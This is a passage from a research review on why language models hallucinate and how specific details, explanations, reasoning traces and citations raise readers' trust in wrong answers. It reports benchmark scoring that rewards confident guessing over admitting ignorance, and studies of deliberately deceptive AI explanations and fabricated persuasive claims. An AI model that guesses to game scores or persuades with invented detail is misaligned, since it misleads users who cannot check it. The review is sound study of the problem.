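Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in two steps. The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The assumptions include that the model's probabilities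 are well calibrated, which pretraining encourages. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly.

The second step explains why later training doesn't remove the guesses. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right once in 365 times, so it earns 0.003 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, as does "sometime in autumn" if the test wants a date. Under these rules a model gets the best score by always giving an exact answer, however poor its information.

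Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence level t with each question and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point and the birthday guess scores −0.99 on average, so "I don't know" does better. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points (the paper prints two, but its own formula gives three).

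Unlike a model taking a benchmark, a guilty suspect knows the truth and can be punished for a false detail. The benchmark's scorer compares every answer with the correct one, but a false date carries no penalty. In the inequality for the guilty suspect, the extra penalty F and the effort c would both be zero for the model. A guess at a birthday always has a small chance of being right, so without the pressure that makes liars vague, the scoring encourages specific guesses even though every answer is checked.

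The paper makes an argument about incentives but does not measure how much they affect models. The link from benchmarks to everyday answers is also indirect. Most of the ten benchmarks test subjects such as mathematics, programming or multiple-choice science, and hardly any resemble a request for a biography. Developers also care about things other than benchmark scores. Still, the problem outlasted the models the paper discussed. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make a similar case and report that confident falsehoods persist in the best models.

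### Which questions draw a guess

Models guess more often on some kinds of questions than on others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four small models 3,000 questions about things that did not exist, so the right response was always to decline. The questions covered 15 relations, such as the country a landmark is in, with 200 questions for each. One answer named Golan Vekstein as the head of Dalete Systems, an invented company, and another placed the invented star Bolo-03459 in Scorpius.

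Lu and colleagues expected the answer to depend on how the model represents each relation internally. A model turns words into long lists of numbers. For some relations, one simple formula converts the numbers for any subject into something close to the numbers for the answer, for example from any landmark to its country. Lu and colleagues call these relations linear. For other relations, no such formula works well, and the model presumably has to rely on what it has learned about each case.

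The more linear a relation was, the more often the models supplied a value for an invented subject. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models, and two larger models showed the same pattern. The researchers haven't shown that linearity causes the guesses. A relation like "country" has a short list of common answers, which may make guessing easier, although their checks suggest this is not the whole explanation. They also told the models to answer with a single short phrase, which left little room for a vague reply.

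With real subjects, the models answered correctly more often when the relation was more linear. So these models are most likely to make up answers about unreal things on the same kinds of question they answer most reliably about real ones. If a model has been dependable at naming the country a landmark is in, a reader has good reason to trust its next answer about a well-known landmark, but much less reason to trust its answer about an obscure one.

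Wrong answers about real subjects were also more often plausible when the relation was linear. For example, one model gave Nike as the developer of the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting. Nike is a company that makes products, so the answer is of the right type, and someone who had never heard of the fitting might well accept it.

### Models that decline

A model's specific answers are more trustworthy if it declines to answer when its information is poor. Suppose it has reliable information about 60 of 100 birthdays. If it gives an exact date every time, about 60% of its dates are right. If it declines to answer for 30 of the 40 it would otherwise guess, 60 of its 70 dates are right, or 86%. An exact date is then a fairly good sign of truth, for much the same reason that checkable detail is in a suspect's statement.

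Some newer models decline more often. ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests for biographies, while the slightly older InstructGPT declined almost none, probably because nobody had trained it to. Ravichander and colleagues found that GPT-4 was about as accurate as GPT-3.5 on questions that had an answer, but better at declining those that had none. One such question was about a supposed meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The best model they tested still responded in 29% of the cases where it should have declined.

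In the more recent HaluCheck experiments, Qiu and colleagues gave 14 models 500 English passages about invented subjects and asked whether each contained false information. The models could answer "uncertain". Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did so more than 90% of the time, while GPT-5 Mini did so only 7% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that stronger models are more aware of the limits of their knowledge.

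That reading seems generous. The published scores imply that GPT-5 Mini correctly called all the other passages false, so it accepted none of the inventions either. The instructions also gave "uncertain" as the right reply to an example passage about an invented novelist. All the models were checking someone else's text for errors, and a model that doesn't accept a passage about an invented company may still name a chief executive for it when a user asks.

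Besides declining to answer, a model could show caution by being vague, for example by writing that Clara Venn was born "in the early 1930s" when it has no exact year. If models often did this, their exact answers would deserve more trust than their vague ones, because they would be vague where they lacked information. Neither a count of refusals nor an error rate for dates detects this kind of caution.

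### How the definition of an error affects the result

Some of the link between detail and error comes from the way researchers define errors. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions using 900 answers from three small models. Human annotators followed one of these definitions, which says an answer contains a hallucination if it contradicts the correct answer or includes a false specific claim, such as a name, date or number. A vague answer that does neither is acceptable, even if it is unhelpful. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of France, "Paris, founded in 1887" counts as a hallucination, but "I am not sure" does not.

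This definition of hallucination is sensible, but it can't be used to test whether specific answers are wrong more often than vague ones. A vague statement can count as an error in fewer ways, so some connection between detail and error would appear even if vague and specific answers misled readers equally often.

Under the other definition, anything that the reference answer does not support is a hallucination, even if it is true. When GPT-5.4 applied this definition, it flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the human annotator had judged free of hallucination, compared with 76 when its instructions were based on the first definition. In a further test with the second definition, deleting the extra material from answers reduced the share of good answers flagged by mistake from 53% to 23%.

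*FActScore* has a milder version of the same problem, because it counts true details as unsupported if they are missing from Wikipedia. It also favours brevity, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. It does not reward completeness, so a model can raise its score by stating only a few safe facts.

These definitions can't explain everything. Experts checked the verse numbers in the answer about Surat al-Hajj and found that one was false, not just missing from a reference. Dates and numbers also did worse than other specific details judged by the same rules.

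### Reversed, absent or only weaker

Relying on detail as a sign of truth would mislead a reader judging either a whole answer or its parts. A more detailed answer is less likely to be entirely right, partly because each added detail is another chance for error. The results for Arabic answers fit this, although they concern length rather than detail. Within an answer, the numbers and dates are the parts to doubt first.

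There is less evidence on whether more specific answers are more likely to get the main point right, which is what most readers mainly care about. A direct test would take many answers to the same questions, sort them by whether the main point was right, and compare how specific the two groups were. *FActScore*, HaluCheck and *HalluTruthQA-4K* were not designed for this. The large drop in accuracy for obscure people shows that models can produce plenty of detail with very little information behind it, which is evidence against a strong positive link between detail and a correct main point. A strong negative link is also unlikely, because when a model declines some questions, the specific answers it does give are more reliable.

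Checkable detail is probably some evidence that the main point of a model's answer is true, but weaker evidence than it is in an alibi, and its strength varies with the model and the subject. A model asked about an obscure botanist may give an exact birth year where a cautious liar would avoid checkable detail, and that year may be the least reliable part of the answer.

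## Wrong answers that come with supporting details

Whether an exact but unreliable birth year does harm depends on how much readers trust it. Several research groups have tested how people react to models' answers by varying what comes with them, such as reasons, facts, sources or just more words.

### Explanations for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants submitted the same wrong answer in nine of those cases. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it.

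For a larger experiment with 308 American adults, the researchers invented a model called Theta. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Theta was right on four and wrong on four. One right answer and one wrong answer came with an explanation of up to 180 words, one of each came with links to three sources, one of each came with both, and one of each came with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

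The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer, or the wrong one, was correct. The explanations could contain plenty of checkable detail. For example, the one Theta gave with the right answer about Brazil put Brazil's population at roughly 213 million, the continent's at about 440 million and Brazil's share at 48%.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
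|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with a bare answer more often when it was wrong because of how the questions were chosen. Kim and colleagues wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they kept only the 12 that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. With two possible answers, that means most people's own guess was wrong and matched Theta's wrong answer. Since agreement with the wrong answers was already higher, an explanation had less room to increase it.

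Without sources, an explanation raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by 4.6 when it was wrong. The 4.6-point rise could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only 308 answers and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 11 points. The evidence is firmer if we include the answers that came with sources. Averaged across answers with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement by about nine points when Theta was right and about seven when it was wrong (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 11).

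Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta justified its answer. Without sources, explanations averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. They wanted to ask one after 65% of the wrong answers that had no explanation or sources, but after only 28% of those with an explanation.

In the terms of the lens model, the explanations had zero validity, because the researchers attached them to right and wrong answers equally often. How much people used them depended on the judgment. The presence of an explanation had a correlation of only about 0.09 with agreement with Theta, but about 0.6 with the rating of Theta's justification. People were right to rate an answer without reasons as poorly justified. But raters in preference training often score an answer's quality rather than choose between yes and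 no, so their verdicts may be closer to the justification ratings than to agreement with Theta.

None of this shows the effect of detail alone, because Theta's answers without an explanation were a single sentence, and the explanations added reasons, figures and up to 180 words at once.

### When details expose the mistake

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. In another, it answered that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

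Specific detail can therefore help a reader catch a mistake. If Theta had written only that Brazil is by far the largest country on the continent, readers would have had no contradiction to find. With the figures, they could check the answer without looking anything up. Kim and colleagues hadn't planned these contradictions, though, and the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways. Most people still agreed with the wrong answer, even though the figures in front of them ruled it out.

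Links to sources also lowered agreement with Theta's wrong answers, from 78.2% to 68.2% when it gave no explanation. Adding an explanation to the links raised agreement again, to 76.9%. The links were all real and relevant, so these results may not hold for irrelevant or invented ones.

The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Another 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. Opening a source may not have caused all of that difference, because participants chose whether to click and careful people may click more. Participants also spent about twice as long on questions where they opened a source. In the first study, which had a more natural setting, people checked sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them, compared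 with 26% in the large experiment.

### More facts, statistics and citations

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the cue itself because it describes an experiment that varied the amount of detail. Using a slider, 304 American adults rated how strongly they believed 12 factual claims and 12 opinions, before and after reading a model's response to each. The slider had no neutral position, so the researchers could count how often people changed sides.

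A low-detail response contained one fact, one citation and at most one statistic, while a high-detail response contained at least two of each. The researchers varied tone independently of detail, making responses hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

People changed sides more often after high-detail responses. The size of the effect comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the odds of an event. It gave high detail a coefficient of 0.87, which means that the odds of changing sides were multiplied by

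e^0.87 ≈ 2.4,

with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 to 3.4. Odds are not probabilities, so this doesn't mean that 2.4 times as many people changed their minds. Someone with a 30% chance of changing sides after a low-detail response would have about a 51% chance after a high-detail one. Strictly, because of how Wu and colleagues set up the regression, the 2.4 applies to the responses that hedged. They found no significant sign that the effect differed for the other tones.

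Participants misread the model's position in about 10% of cases, almost equally often with low detail (350 cases) and high detail (362), so the data don't support the explanation that extra detail only made it clearer which side the model was on.

Detail also doesn't seem to work just by making a response sound more confident. Neutral responses made people significantly more likely to change sides than hedged ones did, but emphatic responses did not. Participants noticed little of the effect of detail. When asked to rate how much the response had influenced them from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 62 for high-detail responses and 59 for low-detail ones.

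On the factual claims, the model was always right, so following it helped participants, whose accuracy rose from 63.3% before reading the response to 80.0% afterwards. The experiment shows that detail makes people more likely to accept an answer, but it doesn't show whether this also happens when the answer is wrong. On the opinions, the model supported the participant's view half the time and opposed it the other half, so its position didn't indicate which side had the better case. An effect of detail on opinions would be more troubling, but the published estimate doesn't separate them from facts.

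Two features of the design may affect the size of the estimate. Wu and colleagues excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the model was always right, these people had resisted it, and the rest may have been easier to persuade. Responses with more facts, statistics and citations are also longer, and the researchers did not keep length constant.

### Longer explanations

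Length can affect people's confidence even when it doesn't help them judge. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all of which newer models have long overtaken. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people each judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. Each answer came in one of three forms:

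- a long explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model
- a short explanation, with a median of 24 to 34 words
- no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", with a median of nine words

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in those with long explanations. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none, where guessing would score 0.5. The data were about four times more likely if the two AUCs were equal than if they differed.

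The extra words often contained little of substance. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The right answer is their velocity. GPT-3.5 gave that answer in a long explanation that contained no names, dates or references. But it also wrote that the carts might move in different directions, which they can't do while stuck together, and repeated that it wasn't completely convinced.

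Some of the effect that Wu and colleagues found could therefore come from length rather than checkable detail. But comparing long and short explanations doesn't isolate the effect of length either, because a longer explanation usually has room for more reasons and facts.

Trusting longer answers more would badly mislead readers of a model like Fanar, whose longer answers contained more errors.

Readers can use a model's wording to judge its answers when the wording reflects how likely those answers are to be right. Steyvers and colleagues looked at what would happen if the model's answers included "I am not sure" when their internal probability was low and "I am sure" when it was high, using only the judgments in which wording and probability happened to match. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations were a problem because they raised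 readers' confidence but didn't track whether the answer was right.

### Reasons for believing something false

A detailed explanation also gives the reader a reason, and people may respond to the reason more than to the details. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate 20 true or false news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then called each headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. Some of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the verdict, while another also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

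| Deliberately wrong verdict | Effect of the verdict alone | Further effect of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a false headline true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Calling a true headline false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

These changes are in points on the five-point scale. In both cases the explanation pushed people further in the wrong direction, though most of the harm came from the verdict. This is more direct evidence of harm than Kim and colleagues found, since the effect was clear for true and false headlines separately.

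The quality of the reasoning mattered too, at least for false headlines. Some explanations were logically invalid, meaning that their reasons wouldn't establish the verdict even if they were all true. When the system called a false headline true, people believed it 0.35 points less after an invalid explanation than after a valid one. Explanations added only 0.32 points on average, so invalid ones presumably added very little. For true headlines, Danry and colleagues found no significant difference between valid and invalid explanations.

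They also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. Length is unlikely to explain this, because the two kinds did not differ significantly in word count, reading level or tone. But the rating scale may explain it, because the researchers measured how far each rating moved. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point when the system confirms it, but can move down by three when the system contradicts it. Wrong verdicts more often contradict what people believe, so they leave more room for ratings to change. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and it doesn't show that false explanations are inherently more convincing.

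Their paper opens with an imagined case in which real details support a false claim. A chatbot tells someone that vaccine production is a leading cause of climate change because processes called lyophilization and chromatography release greenhouse gases. Vaccine makers do use both processes, but there is no evidence that either is a significant source of emissions. A reader who looked up the two terms would find that they were real, much as someone who checked Renze's invented memoir would have found that her employers were real.

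### False trust and reasoning traces

Many recent models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This reasoning trace can contain dozens of steps that an expert could check, but readers without that expertise can't check them in practice.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such readers react. They recruited people who had finished high school but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems, which came from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers:

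| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.1 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.4 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.3 | 43.6% |
| Explanation written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.3 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.4 | 40.9% |

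Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". They write that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards significantly increased it, but in their own figures it was highest among people who saw only the answer. Reasoning traces made people accept more right answers and did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. Explanations written afterwards made people accept more of both, but the increase was much larger for right answers.

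The group shown arguments for and against accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, 46.9%. This result is promising but uncertain, because each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers. Every percentage in that column therefore has a margin of error of about ten points.

The study also contains stronger evidence of misplaced trust. After each problem, participants said whether the material had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a reasoning trace helpful, and 35.6% of the time when they didn't.

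Finding a trace helpful was a weak sign that the answer was right, but people treated it as a strong one. The answer was right in about 55% of the cases where people found the trace helpful and 44% of the cases where they did not (calculated from the published figures). People judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%) than when they found it helpful (55.8%), because unhelpful traces made them more sceptical of the answer. These figures come from one group of 25 people, so they are rough too.

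### What people fall back on when they don't know

Readers who know something about the subject have another way to judge an answer. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an experiment in which 205 people rated their trust in right and wrong answers from 1 to 7. Every answer came with an explanation, and those for the wrong answers defended the mistake. After each rating, participants said what they had mainly relied on:

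| What participants relied on | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases, and on their own knowledge in only 20% to 25%. Someone who recognises a mistake will naturally report relying on their own knowledge, so the cases where people relied on the explanation are mostly those where they had no other way to judge the answer. The explanations barely helped them tell right answers from wrong ones in those cases, but this doesn't show that reading an explanation stops people from noticing mistakes.

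Of the kinds of evidence in the explanations, citations and statistics raised trust most consistently. In nearly every subject, people trusted explanations that contained them more than explanations that appealed only to patterns the model had learned. In mathematics and logic, equations raised trust about as much. The explanations varied in length only from two to five sentences, so length is less likely to explain the difference in trust here than in the experiment with Theta.

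*AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes similar results from two large studies in *Science* and *Nature*, in which chatbots changed people's views on candidates and policies. The chatbots did this mainly by presenting many factual claims, some of them fabricated, rather than by adapting their arguments to the person's character.

People may be persuaded even when they don't believe the details. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, combined an experiment on 602 people with ten sessions in which participants thought aloud while reading deceptive arguments from models. Some participants distrusted particular details but still found the story plausible and were persuaded by it. Others may not have examined the details one by one. If this is common, a fabricated statistic can persuade by filling a gap in the argument, and a reader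 who later doubts the number may still keep the conclusion.

That mechanism differs from the one behind the verifiability approach, and from the reasoning of mock jurors who took a witness's memory for small details as a sign of a good memory in general. A juror who stopped believing the detail about the Milk Duds would presumably also trust the witness less.

### An experiment that would isolate checkable detail

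None of these experiments shows how much checkable detail, apart from everything that usually comes with it, makes people accept a wrong answer:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Why it doesn't isolate detail in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation or none | Reasons and length changed too |
| Wu and colleagues | Number of facts, statistics and citations | Length changed too, and the model was always right on facts |
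| Steyvers and colleagues | Length of the explanation | Reasons and detail could change too |
| Danry and colleagues | Explanation or bare verdict | Reasons and length changed too |
| Palod and colleagues | Kind of explanation | The kinds differed in length, reasoning and detail |
| *When AI Persuades* | Kind of evidence, among other things | The explanations made different arguments |

*When AI Persuades* comes closest, because it included both right and wrong answers and compared citations and statistics with a much vaguer kind of support, an appeal to the model's training. But that appeal is a different and weaker reason to believe an answer, not a vague version of an explanation that cites a study.

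A cleaner test would keep the argument the same and change only how specific it is. Suppose that the invented Clara Venn was a botanist and that readers have never heard of her. Researchers could write four answers to the question of what she did for a living, each exactly 16 words long:

| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Right | She was a botanist. She graduated from Leeds in 1953 and wrote three books on mosses. | She was a botanist. She graduated from university quite young and wrote several books on plants. |
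| Wrong | She was a chemist. She graduated from Leeds in 1953 and wrote three papers on dyes. | She was a chemist. She graduated from university quite young and wrote several papers on chemicals. |

Each reader would see only one version of the answer about Clara Venn, and other versions of the answers about other people and subjects. They would judge whether each answer's main point was right. Because the tone, length and argument structure stay the same, any difference between the columns would come from the specific details.

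The bottom row matters most. If people accepted "chemist" more often in the specific version, the detail would be leading them to accept a mistake, which is the weakness at issue. If they accepted it less often, the detail would be helping them avoid the mistake, as the population figures helped some people avoid Theta's mistake about Brazil. The second result seems unlikely here, because the answer doesn't contradict itself and readers have no knowledge to compare it with. It might well appear if readers could search the web, since "Leeds in 1953" would give them something to look for.

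Researchers would also have to decide whether the details in the wrong answers should be true. Clara Venn might really have graduated from Leeds in 1953 and still not have been a chemist. A reader who checked only the degree would then become more confident in the mistake. If the degree was invented too, the same check would show that it was false. An experiment would need both true and invented details if it let people check them, but not otherwise.

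The study would have to be large. Suppose detail raises acceptance of wrong answers from 78% to 83%, about the rise Kim and colleagues saw when they added an explanation without sources. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise that size, researchers would need about 1,000 judgments of each version, over three times as many as Kim and colleagues had. With eight questions per person, two in each version, they would need roughly 500 people.

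## Citations that readers do not open

A citation is the plainest kind of checkable detail because it shows readers where to look. It is also easier to study than most, because researchers can add one to an answer with only a few extra characters and without changing the argument or tone, whereas the explanations in earlier experiments added reasons, figures and length all at once. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and link to the pages they found, so readers have plenty of citations to check.

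### A number in square brackets

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut each one to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five, each shown as a number in square brackets. Hovering over a number displayed a web address.

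For about half of the people who saw citations, the addresses were the top Google results for the answer. The others got addresses picked at random from the results for earlier participants' questions. Even the relevant pages were not the answer's real sources, because the search took place after ChatGPT had written it. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10:

| Citations shown | Answers rated | Average trust |
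|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

One citation raised trust significantly, and four more added almost nothing. The total effect is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. It is also less certain than the published tests suggest, because they treat all 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person gave about ten.

Participants given random citations trusted the answers 0.27 points less than those given relevant ones, after adjustment for age, politics and other characteristics. Ding and colleagues still conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their figures support this only weakly. Trust was between 0.1 and 0.3 points higher with random citations than with none, depending on whether the difference is calculated from the adjusted estimates or the raw averages, and the margin of error is at least 0.2 points either way.

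The gap between random and relevant citations is hard to explain, because the two looked identical until someone hovered over them, and participants did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Even if finding an irrelevant address lowered a rating by a full point, the average would fall by only about 0.1. Much of the rest of the gap could be a chance difference between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got relevant ones. The comparison between cited and uncited answers is more informative. Participants trusted cited answers more, although they had seen no address for nine out of ten of them.

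When people checked a random citation, the advantage disappeared. Those answers averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the 7.73 for uncited answers. Across all cited answers, more checking was associated with lower trust. Finding an irrelevant address may lower trust, but people who already doubt an answer may also be more likely to check it. Ding and colleagues expected doubt to lead to checking, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. Trust in later answers did not fall after a participant checked a random citation, so checking one seems to have had little effect on how participants saw the chatbot.

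Nobody marked the answers right or wrong, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the extra trust was misplaced. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links also raised trust in AI search results, even when the links were wrong or invented.

### How often people look

Readers rarely hovered over a number, although doing so takes little effort. In everyday use, people follow links even less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses a month of web browsing by 900 Americans. They clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to AI Overviews, the summaries Google places on its results pages.

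Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even so, the students hovered over and clicked on references less than 25% of the time with every chatbot. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with about 22% hovering and 12% clicking. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, including for a chatbot with less accurate references. The sample is too small for precise percentages, but the pattern matches the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where most participants never opened a source.

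Some people don't open citations even though they know they should. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people said they valued sources as evidence they could inspect, but some admitted that clicking through felt like too much effort. Several suggested that chatbots quote the relevant passage next to the claim.

Readers can reasonably leave links unopened if the links are nearly always good and little depends on the answer, but the quality of links varies. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) evaluates a government-funded service built to answer questions about the EU before a referendum. Experts who reviewed its web-search answers objected to a cited source in over a third of them, nearly always because they found it untrustworthy or irrelevant. Fluent, on-topic answers also relied on sources the experts rejected, so the quality of an answer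 did not indicate whether its sources were good.

### Votes between two answers

The largest body of evidence on how people respond to citations comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used a public website to collect votes on answers from models that can search the web. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Between March and May 2025 the site gathered about 24,000 conversations from 11,650 people in 136 countries, and 12,652 votes.

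To rank the models, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning the results of paired contests into scores. Each language model gets a score s, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes.

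LMSYS (2024), the group behind the older Chatbot Arena, had extended the formula to measure how strongly votes are associated with an answer's length and formatting. The extended formula takes the difference between the two models' scores and adds a coefficient multiplied by the difference between their answers on a feature such as length. If the coefficient is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than the models' scores alone would predict.

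Miroyan and colleagues found a statistically significant coefficient of 0.209 for the number of citations. They rescaled the differences before fitting the formula, so the coefficient gives the effect of one unit on the rescaled measure, not of one extra citation. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead would win about 55% of the time. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334. Arena, which runs the site, had earlier analyzed about 7,000 of the votes using a formula that included length, the number of citations and the kinds of website cited. Length and the number of citations both still mattered, so the preference for answers with more citations is not just a preference for longer answers.

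### Citations that don't support the claim

The researchers then asked whether the quality of the citations mattered. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims, each with the page it cited. The model also labelled whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant, and human experts checked some of the labels.

Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Miroyan and colleagues plot the confidence intervals without printing their end points, but both coefficients are clearly positive. The coefficient for contradicting citations was not significantly different from zero, perhaps because voters noticed some of the contradictions or because there were too few to measure an effect.

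King, Miroyan and Wu suggest in *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference* that references make an answer feel grounded even to people who don't click on them. The votes fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because they show only a correlation between citations and preference. An answer that covers more material will tend to have more citations of every kind, including irrelevant ones, and people may be voting for the coverage.

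Voters didn't judge answers only by the number of links, either. Models that reason at length before answering cited fewer sources than similar models that don't, yet the three best performers, which won more than 60% of their contests, included reasoning models. Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often, while those that cited technology sites, blogs or social media won slightly more often. Miroyan and colleagues looked at some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia pages were often too broad, or out of date for questions about current events.

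These findings are about models from the spring of 2025. The site had collected 183,043 votes by the end of January 2026 (Arena, 2026), so the citation analysis covers about 7% of them.

### Voters who know the subject

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a similar site for scientific questions, produced a different result. It collected 20,832 votes from researchers. The 102 who took part in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The two models in each contest received the same 30 passages from scientific papers, and each wrote an answer that cited them.

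| Feature of the answer | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers gave answers hardly any credit for the number of citations. They favoured answers whose citations supported the claims and marked down those whose citations didn't. In lens model terms, their use of citations as a cue matched the cue's validity much more closely than the public's did.

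Expertise may explain the difference, since someone who works in a field may recognise from a title and date that a paper can't support the claim next to it, without opening it. But the two sites also differ in other ways. SciArena's models chose from the same set of passages, while Search Arena's models ran their own searches across the web and could return much worse pages. Zhao and colleagues also counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, though contradictions should be easier to spot. We can't tell from this comparison how the same people would vote on both sites.

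### When only the better answer has sources

Reliable information about sources can also help people who aren't experts. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed online workers pairs of answers to 30 questions. One answer in each pair drew on relevant documents that covered the question well. The other drew on documents that were only partly relevant, or on none. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing the same pair with an explanation attached to each answer.

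Workers compared a better answer with a worse one before and after seeing explanations, with 100 comparisons for each of three kinds of explanation. For source attribution, the better answer came with a list of supporting passages, and the worse one with a notice that it could not be traced to specific documents. Workers switched from the worse answer to the better one in 23 of these 100 comparisons. They switched in 27 when individual statements were linked to sources, and in 19 when notes described what an answer had left out. Across all 300 comparisons, workers trusted the better answer more than the worse one in 84 before the explanations and in 165 afterwards.

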